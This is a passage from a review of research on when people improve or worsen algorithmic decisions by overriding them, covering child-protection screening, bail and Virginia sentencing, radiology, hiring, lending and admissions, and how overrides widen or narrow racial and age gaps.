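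Deciding in teams might also help, since a colleague can question a weak reason for ignoring a score. Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams, though larger teams did better on some measures of fairness. Team size was not random, and every team had at least two people, so this comparison barely tests whether deciding in teams helps. In Allegheny, a call worker and sometimes a supervisor decided without a team meeting, and they still departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones.

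The choice of outcome matters. Angelova and colleagues judged bail decisions by the same kind of misconduct that the tool predicted. The Larimer tool predicted removal, but Grimon and Mills looked at hospital visits, so workers could do well by pursuing something the score measured only indirectly. Their trial found no detectable effect on removals or new reports, so a study limited to those outcomes would have found no benefit from the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out even a large effect on removals.

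Much of the contrast between bail and child protection disappears when the studies make similar comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a tool. The nearest equivalent is the simulated rule in Larimer County, where the workers' advantage was small and uncertain. The Larimer County trial itself compared decisions made with and without a score, as the Dane County trial did, and the results of those two trials do differ. This may be because the decisions have different effects. Danser and colleagues suspect that the type of bail rarely changes what a defendant does, whereas an investigation can remove a child from danger, so choosing the right case matters more.

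Limited staff time may also restrain child-protection workers more than judges. Both counties investigated about the same share of reports with the tool as without it. If a worker sends an investigator to one family out of fear of blame, there is less time for other families, so the worker has to consider which child is in more danger. Judges who jail a defendant out of the same fear seldom have to release someone else.

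## What do overrides do in medicine, hiring, lending and admissions?

In medicine and lending, as in child protection, people seem to improve on a tool mainly when they have facts it lacks, and they tend to do worse when they reinterpret facts it has already used. The evidence from hiring is less favourable to human discretion, and in admissions it is hard to tell which decisions were right.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

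Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both, in random order. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray.

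Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so selective labels are a problem here too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the image and the patient's history.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. General distrust of the AI is unlikely to explain why its predictions did not improve average accuracy, since only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate.

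The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it added to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own. They gave the AI too little weight. They also counted some evidence twice, because they and the AI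 had examined the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 50%, so it adds no new information and she should stay at 50%. If she treated the prediction as a separate opinion and gave it full weight, she would move to 80%. With a weight of 0.26, she would move to 59%.

In another case, the AI's prediction is 2% because of details she missed. If that evidence is independent of hers, the correct estimate is about 8%, but giving the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 lowers her estimate only to 34%.

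Double counting can also push her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives about 70% for patients with a shadow like this one, a prediction of 40% is reassuring and she should lower her estimate, even though 40% looks worrying when only 20% of patients have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by how a radiologist who counted evidence twice would respond. In the table, error is the difference between a radiologist's stated probability and the experts' verdict, which is either 0% or 100%.

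| Expected response to the AI | Share of cases | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to an increase of only about 0.2 points.

Whether radiologists improved results by departing from the AI therefore depended on the AI's confidence. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction, so departing from it made results worse, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. Rambachan found a similar pattern in his New York simulation, where replacing judges' decisions worked best for the safest and riskiest defendants.

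Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case for one of the two main conditions. They found that even if a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, radiologists should be involved in only about half of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This result assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

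Training might therefore be worthwhile, though it is unclear who would benefit most. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones would. A 2026 study by Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

The radiologists were reading old cases, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. But they were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the images, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

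### Guidelines for preventing strokes

A doctor who departs from a guideline may disagree with it or may not know about it. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, try to separate these two reasons. They study anticoagulants, which reduce the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They search doctors' notes to find when each doctor first mentions the guideline. After that, doctors follow it more closely, but still far from perfectly.

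Strictly speaking, a doctor overrides a guideline only if she knows about it. Suppose doctors depart from a guideline 100 times, and in 40 of those cases they have never heard of it. Publicity could prevent at most those 40 departures, while a strict rule could prevent all 100, including any made for a good reason. For example, a doctor might know that the patient often falls, which makes bleeding on an anticoagulant more dangerous. Abaluck and colleagues point out that stricter adherence could help or harm patients, depending on whether doctors have information that the guideline leaves out.

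The notes are an imperfect measure of whether a doctor knows a guideline, because a doctor can know it for years without writing it down. Some departures from the guideline that look like ignorance may therefore be deliberate.

Stroke records alone can't show which overrides were right, because they don't show how the same patient would have fared under the other decision. Researchers also need to estimate how much treatment would have helped each kind of patient.

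### Managers who hire against a test

An employer learns how long someone stays in a job only after hiring them. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (the highest rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers also had interviews and CVs, and could hire against the test's advice.

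The main outcome was job tenure. Workers who left had stayed a median of 99 days, and the firms had paid for training that took up the first weeks. The September 2017 version of the paper, the source of the figures here, estimates that workers stayed about 25% longer if they were hired after their location introduced the test, so the test contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception each time a manager hires someone over a higher-rated applicant who goes unhired. The exception rate is the total divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group of applicants. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. She has passed over seven greens for the yellow, which makes seven exceptions. The maximum is 60, which she would have reached by hiring four reds over all 15 greens and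 yellows. Her exception rate is 7 out of 60, or 12%.

Managers' average exception rate was 22%. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher made hires who stayed 6% less time. The comparison is between managers at the same location and adjusts for the number and ratings of their applicants.

Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires. If they had made exceptions mainly because they had information that the test did not include, their hires should have been better, so bias or mistakes must explain a substantial share of the exceptions. Some exceptions could still have been good.

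Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the managers had good reasons that the comparison missed. For example, a manager might hire a yellow applicant because that month's greens were unusually weak. They compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same group whom the firm hired in a later month. Greens hired later stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them.

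This comparison recovers some of the missing outcomes, but only for passed-over applicants who eventually got a job. If managers later picked the best of the passed-over applicants, the comparison makes the test's advice look better than it was.

Managers do not appear to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions was associated with 0.11 fewer units per hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain in productivity.

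The data record hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow applicant would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. The result held when the researchers used only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

These managers were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The jobs they filled also involved simple, individual work. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's own information may be more valuable for skilled jobs with complex tasks.

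### Lenders with and without a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested discretion in a randomised experiment on 428 lenders, which were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They belonged to a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and produced a credit score and a recommended credit limit.

Half of the lenders had a slider to raise or lower the limit based on their expertise and private information. The others saw only the model's recommendation but could still lend more or less than it suggested. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than lenders with a model that decides alone.

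Departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Their customers' payment records and later credit scores also improved more. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues think the model could already use the information these firms made public.

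Lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks when competing for a customer, but their future sales orders also grew more. If they accepted extra risk to win business, their decisions would wrongly look like mistakes in a study that measured only repayment, which is another case of the omitted payoff problem.

### Loan officers who approve what the model refuses

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided every application. A legal cap on interest rates prevented the company from charging risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses, and the model rejected so many applicants that it hurt the company's growth. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

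The model uses over 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period. The loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the staff member who handled the application. The model had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with the estimated profit under the model's recommendation. On average, officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers did better than the model in 52% of cases. The effects varied widely, and the middle half spanned more than 6 percentage points.

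Officers added more value when their written comments contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse when an application was complex and, to a smaller extent, at busy times and just before dinner.

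In July 2024 the company began judging officers explicitly on defaults as well as on how many loans they approved. Personal connections then did less harm, and the hard-to-record information became more valuable. Complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers were right to refuse people whom the model would have approved. For loans that the model would have refused, Chen and colleagues had to assume what the company would otherwise have earned on the money. Their conclusions stayed the same when they assumed a return equal to the average interest rate on recent loans.

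A randomised experiment in car lending seems to conflict with the slider study. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that loans decided by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans decided by people. People performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that discretion helped with opaque borrowers, who might seem to be the hardest cases.

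The two results are compatible because complexity and opacity are different problems. A complex application may contain many recorded facts, which an algorithm can weigh more consistently than a tired loan officer can. An opaque borrower has few, so an officer can learn a lot from a conversation. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' findings that officers did worse with complex applications and better when they had information that was hard to record.

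How loan officers approach the advice may also affect their accuracy. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with researcher Tian Lu, describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Encouraging scrutiny differs from encouraging overrides, because an officer who checks a recommendation carefully may still accept it.

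### Admissions officers and two different scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether admissions decisions depend on which of two similarly accurate models produces an applicant's score. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Both models estimated an applicant's chance of admission from past decisions, one using a single year of applications and the other using two.

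Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the highest chance of admission. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display. The officers did not know which model it came from, and the display did not show how uncertain the score was. The officers also had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which neither model used.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%). For them, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

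Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But when officers saw the lower score, they admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so one more percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The trial shows that officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but it could have missed an effect of that size.

The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them as a rough guide and ignored small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. The university presented the score as a way to decide which applications needed attention first, without a recommendation, so officers had no specific advice to override.

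The study also can't show whether relying more on the scores would have improved admissions, because the models predicted officers' decisions, not whether those decisions were right. Later grades would offer a partial check, since they exist only for students who enrolled.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

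This is a demanding standard. In the earlier example of adherence, a judge made errors in 25% of cases on her own and 22% when she used a tool but overrode it at random, while the tool alone made errors in 19%. The combination did badly by Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, even though the tool had made the judge more accurate. If the law requires a human decision, the improvement over the human alone may matter more than the comparison with the tool alone.

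People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This is consistent with the fact that overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. A person who is usually right when she disagrees with the AI is more likely to meet that condition.

The radiology results fit this pattern, because the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists and they did not fully benefit from its predictions. The bail results from the mid-Atlantic city also fit, since only about 10% of judges did better than the tool. The Dane County results fit less well, because the commissioner did better than the tool alone on some outcomes but did not measurably improve when he saw its advice.

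The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate the models of 2025 and 2026. As models improve, AI will outperform people at more tasks. If the same pattern holds, people working with AI will do worse than the AI alone more often, even where its help makes them more accurate than they would be unaided.

Better models may also leave people with less information that the models lack. The Chinese lender's system already uses language models and image recognition to analyse some applications. Radiologists may lose the advantage of knowing a patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues write that the AI wasn't trained on patient histories because of logistics and privacy law, so a newer model could use them if hospitals overcame those obstacles.

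## Do overrides narrow or widen gaps between groups?

Overrides can widen or narrow gaps between groups. In New York City's violent felony cases, nearly all of the gap in release between Black and white defendants arose when judges overrode the tool's advice. In Allegheny County's child-protection office, workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the scores from that office's tool would have produced alone.

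### Splitting a gap into two parts

Both recommendations and overrides can contribute to a gap in decisions between groups. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges never release anyone the tool recommends detaining. They override 20% of the release recommendations in group A and 30% in group B. The release rates are then 64% and 56%, and the whole 8-point gap comes from overrides.

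Equal override rates can also preserve much of a gap that is already in the scores. If the tool recommends release for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and judges override a quarter of those recommendations in both groups, the release rates are 60% and 45%. The judges have treated people with the same recommendation alike, but the gap between the groups is still 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in the tool's recommendations.

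When both the tool's recommendations and the override rates differ between groups, the share of the gap attributed to each depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the tool recommends release for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and judges override 20% and 30% of those recommendations, respectively. The release rates are 64% and 42%, a gap of 22 points. If group B had group A's override rate, its release rate would be 48%, so overrides account for 6 points and recommendations for 16. If group B instead had group A's recommendations, its release rate would be 56%, so recommendations account for 14 points and overrides for 8. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to report both.

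Judges may also release people against the tool's advice. Let r be the share of a group whom the tool recommends for release, h the share of those recommendations that judges override, and l the share of recommendations against release that they override. Then

release rate = l + r × (1 − h − l).

If h and l are the same in both groups, the gap in decisions is the gap in recommendations multiplied by (1 − h − l). With h and l both at 25%, a 20-point gap shrinks to 10 points. If judges decided by tossing a coin, both would be 50% and the gap would disappear. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, because frequent overrides in both directions shrink a gap even when they are random.

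### Virginia's sentencing reform

The most detailed evidence on overrides and group gaps comes from Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges there changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The figures below come from their 2019 working paper of the same name, except where the text mentions the published version's *Online Appendix* (2023).

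In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk tool to choose them. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent conviction and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record.

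If the total was below a cut-off, a box was ticked on the judge's worksheet to recommend diversion, which usually meant probation but could mean a short jail term instead of prison. The judge could ignore the recommendation. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors also influenced many of the decisions attributed to judges in the study.

Judges responded to the tool's recommendations. People who scored just above the cut-off for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges overrode 56% of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16% of the people for whom the tool had not recommended it.

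Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's overall effect by comparing changes in eligible cases with changes in cases the tool did not cover. In the appendix, they estimate that incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.8), sentence length by about 4% (standard error 2.3) and new felony convictions within three years of sentencing by 0.8 points (standard error 0.5). None of these increases is statistically significant at the 5% level. When they counted the three years from release instead, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is statistically significant. These results provide no good evidence that the tool reduced crime.

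Incarceration did not fall, even though the tool could only recommend leniency, apparently because judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for custody. Similarly, Virginia's separate tool for sex offences could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but after its introduction, incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some protection from public anger over a lenient sentence.

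### Young defendants

The clearest pattern in the overrides was by age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's risk score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added 9. Among people with the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older people to be rated low risk.

Judges partly undid this. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older person with the same score and guideline sentence. In an appendix analysis that also compares defendants sentenced by the same judge, young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points after the tool was introduced, and their sentences became about 12% longer.

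This leniency has a long history in law because young people are less to blame for what they did, even though they are more likely to offend again. The same conflict arises outside Virginia. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) summarises a study by Stevenson and Slobogin of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. On the tool's violence scale, 18-year-olds score on average twice as high as 40-year-olds. Seven other tools with public formulas give youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

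Suppose a judge can imprison only one of two groups of 100 offenders. If freed, 30 people in the younger group would reoffend, compared with 20 in the older group, so imprisoning the younger group would prevent 10 more people from reoffending. The judge may predict both rates perfectly and still imprison the older group because she considers young people less culpable. A study that counts only reoffending would treat her choice as an error, which is another example of the omitted payoff problem.

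This defence of leniency is stronger in sentencing than in bail, where the law often allows judges to consider only risk. Stevenson and Doleac think judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial, so earlier studies may have overstated how often bail judges predict wrongly. This reluctance is unlikely to explain much of the result from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the tool even among defendants of similar age.

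### Black and white defendants

Virginia's tool did not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The four factors that contributed most to the difference in scores were earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status, though employment and marital status involve no wrongdoing.

Judges' overrides added to this gap. Among people the tool had not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert a Black defendant than a white one with a similar score and guideline sentence. Among those it had recommended, the difference was not statistically significant.

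Stevenson and Doleac report in their appendix that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. To check whether judges were responding to real differences in risk that the tool had missed, they added a second risk prediction based on more information, including race. The gap hardly changed. The judges may still have known relevant facts that neither prediction included.

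A second study of the same tool, by Tulane University researcher Ho, covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions (Tulane University, 2024). Ho found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 11% more likely for fraud. But judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail more often when the defendant was Black. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that Black defendants received probation 6% less often than similar white defendants and that their jail terms averaged a month longer. The tool did narrow the gap between men and women.

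Both studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly, but they disagree about in which group this happened. Ho found it among people recommended for diversion, and Stevenson and Doleac found it among people without that recommendation.

Despite this, the racial gap in sentences across the state did not measurably change after the tool was introduced. Judges had already been giving Black defendants harsher sentences, so a tool that scored Black defendants as riskier did not necessarily widen the gap. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 12% rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges who responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' relative sentences rose by about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac describe that analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that a tool with little effect on the statewide gap may widen it in the courts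 that use the tool most.

### What if judges had followed the tool?

Stevenson and Doleac simulated full adherence by replacing the actual sentences of people who had a risk score with the sentences they would have received under a fixed rule. The tool recommended diversion but did not specify a sentence for people above the cut-off, or whether a low-risk person facing prison should receive probation or a short jail term, so they tested four rules in the appendix. The table shows the changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points.

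| Sentence for low-risk people | Sentence for everyone else | All eligible people | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Actual sentence | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison | Actual sentence | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison | Average for people with the same score and guideline sentence | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
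| No custody | Average for people with the same score and guideline sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

Judges' discretion to override the tool limited the rise in young defendants' relative chance of incarceration to 4 points. Without that discretion, the chance would have risen by 8 to 16 points, depending on the rule.

The results for race are much weaker. None of the four changes in incarceration is statistically significant at the 5% level. Under the first rule, Black defendants' sentences would have become about 18% longer relative to white defendants', but there was no clear change under the other three. The first rule gives low-risk people no custody, so it turns a racial difference in scores into a large difference in punishment.

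The published abstract says that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration, which is true under three of the four rules. Incarceration would have risen under the third rule, probably because a group's average sentence is above zero even if judges diverted some of its members, so everyone above the cut-off goes to jail. Average sentences would have been 12% to 51% shorter under all four rules.

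None of this requires an assumption about crime. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac did not simulate reoffending because they thought it too speculative to guess what imprisoned people would have done if free. The published version includes such an estimate, which is the slight rise in reoffending mentioned earlier.

The tool could not have prevented much crime in any case. Its AUC was only 0.58, and a machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more information reached 0.59. They note that the tool covers only nonviolent offenders, who are more alike than defendants in general and therefore harder to rank.

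### Child-protection workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, child welfare workers reduced the racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers reports of abuse and neglect from August 2016 to May 2018, when workers had the first version of the county's screening tool. It compares their decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every report scoring 15 or more, the level at which the tool labelled a family high risk.

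If workers had followed the rule, they would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points. They actually investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The middle two rows of the table are calculated from Cheng and colleagues' figures.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Of these, workers did not investigate | 31% | 35% |
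| Of the rest, workers investigated anyway | 45% | 40% |
| Workers investigated, all children | 62% | 53% |

The gap narrowed because workers departed from the rule so often, in both directions, and not because they were more lenient towards Black families with similar scores. On both sides of the cut-off, they were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children. If they had departed from the rule equally often for both groups, the gap would have been about 5 points, by the formula above. The differences between the groups in the middle rows raised it to 9.

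These differences don't prove that workers were biased, because scores from 15 to 20 are all above the cut-off, and Black children in that range may have had higher scores than white children in it. The workers also weren't choosing at random, since earlier research in the county found that they were good at noticing danger when a technical fault had made a family's score too low.

The size of the tool's racial gap also depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any between 10 and 20. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because it matches the screen's labels and gives about the same number of investigations as the workers' decisions. The workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off in that range. But the county never had a rule based on these cut-offs, so a worker's decision that differed from the cut-off's result was not always an override.

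The difference is smaller when the comparison is with the period before the tool. From January 2015 to July 2016, workers investigated 52.5% of Black children and 41.2% of white children, a gap of 11.3 points. With the tool, the gap narrowed to 9 points because the investigation rate rose more for white children than for Black children. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra investigations helped.

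### What the workers said

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues visited the office, watched staff handle reports, and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. They concluded that workers looked at each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses, including its reliance on old records. GroupLens' blog post about the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes one worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found that workers in Douglas County, Colorado, made the same complaint about their tool.

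If Black parents are more likely to have old records, workers who discount those records could narrow a racial gap without intending to. The interviews are only suggestive evidence for this explanation, because they took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers the racial statistics before asking what they thought of them.

### Did the smaller gap cost accuracy?

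Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. By that measure, the smaller gap came with lower accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened.

This measure has a problem when the worker and the rule disagree, because the worker's decision can change the outcome. For example, a child is probably less likely to be removed and more likely to be reported again if there is no investigation.

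Cheng and colleagues concluded from the interviews that workers were pursuing fundamentally different outcomes from the ones the tool predicts. A lower accuracy score could then reflect a different aim, as it could for judges who are lenient with young defendants.

The outcome data may also be unfair. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that when police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a prediction can become less accurate about arrests without becoming less accurate about crime. They studied changes to algorithms rather than human overrides, using data on people scored with COMPAS, but the same reasoning applies to overrides. If neighbours or teachers report Black families more readily, a worker who discounts earlier reports will seem less accurate than she is.

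The argument depends on how biased the data are. Critics of earlier work on COMPAS point out that Black defendants in the data have more prior arrests on average, and that prior arrests help predict reoffending. If a family's old reports reflect real danger to a child, ignoring them makes that danger easier to miss, whatever the effect on the racial gap.

The gap between groups in decisions can also shrink while the gap in accuracy grows. Cheng and colleagues report that the county's official evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigation rates but may have widened the one in accuracy.

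### Experiments with volunteers

Experiments can show whether people respond differently to the same score when only the defendant's group changes. In a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen, volunteers who saw risk scores raised their estimates more readily for Black defendants and lowered them more readily for white ones. A score can therefore widen a gap even if the tool treats both groups alike. Stevenson and Doleac cite another 2019 experiment, by Skeem and colleagues, in which practising judges read about invented cases. Risk information widened the gap between the sentences they gave richer and poorer defendants.

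Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart describing the AI's ethnic bias. Every participant did all three, in varying order.

The profiles came from real criminal records in the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each record for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, with names and ages drawn at random. Because the records were the same across groups, a difference in parole rates would reflect how participants treated sex or race. The researchers also balanced the AI's recommendations to avoid favouring any group.

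With the charts, participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias and performed the task better than when they decided alone. But their decisions were only marginally fairer than with balanced recommendations and no charts. Much of the gain over unaided decisions may therefore have come from the balanced advice, which a real tool might not give.

The researchers generated the bias figures in the charts at random, half low and half high, rather than measuring the AI. Participants who became fairer therefore could not have been correcting a known bias in the advice. A reminder about bias may have made them more careful, and that effect could wear off in an office where the same chart appears every day. The study is too small and too unlike a real parole hearing to show how a parole board would respond.

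### When would overrides make decisions fairer?

There are few studies, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions as limited. Their review draws partly on a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues. Still, the cases above give some reason to expect different results in different settings.

Overrides are most likely to correct unfairness when the gap in scores comes from facts that matter little to the decision and the decision-maker has better evidence about the case. A call worker who has just heard a detailed allegation can reasonably give less weight to a parent's old prison record. Overrides can also correct a score that is accurate but conflicts with a lawful aim, as with young defendants in Virginia.

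Overrides are more likely to add unfairness when the recommendations are already similar across groups, because overrides then have little to correct. New York's judges received almost identical recommendations for Black and white defendants, and part of the gap they created came from counting criminal history and housing again, which the recommendations already took into account. RAND found smaller racial gaps in detention among judges who followed the tool more often, which fits this pattern.

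A gap can also arise when no decision-maker treats the groups differently. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants in each of two courts. In the first court, 80% of the defendants are white, the rest are Black, and the judge overrides 20% of the recommendations. In the second, 80% are Black, the rest are white, and the judge overrides 50%. Neither judge considers race. Across the two courts, 74% of white defendants and 56% of Black defendants are released.

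Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, where an earlier draft of Albright's study found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation to release. Checking each judge for bias would not reveal such a gap, and training judges to ignore race would not close it. The gap would narrow only if courts overrode recommendations at more similar rates.

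## Which override rules work, and how can an organisation test its own?

When courts override recommendations at very different rates, gaps between groups can appear even if every judge treats the groups equally, so an organisation has good reason to set a common rule. It can let staff override freely, require reasons or approval, limit the number of overrides or the facts that justify one, or try to improve staff judgement. The evidence for most of these rules is indirect because it comes from places that used one rule without comparing it with another. The lending experiment by Costello and colleagues is an exception because it gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders more discretion.

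Free discretion helped in that experiment when customers had published little about themselves. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, where judges also had free discretion, most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct oversight policy, because a policy's effect depends on how well the people under it predict.

### Reasons and approval

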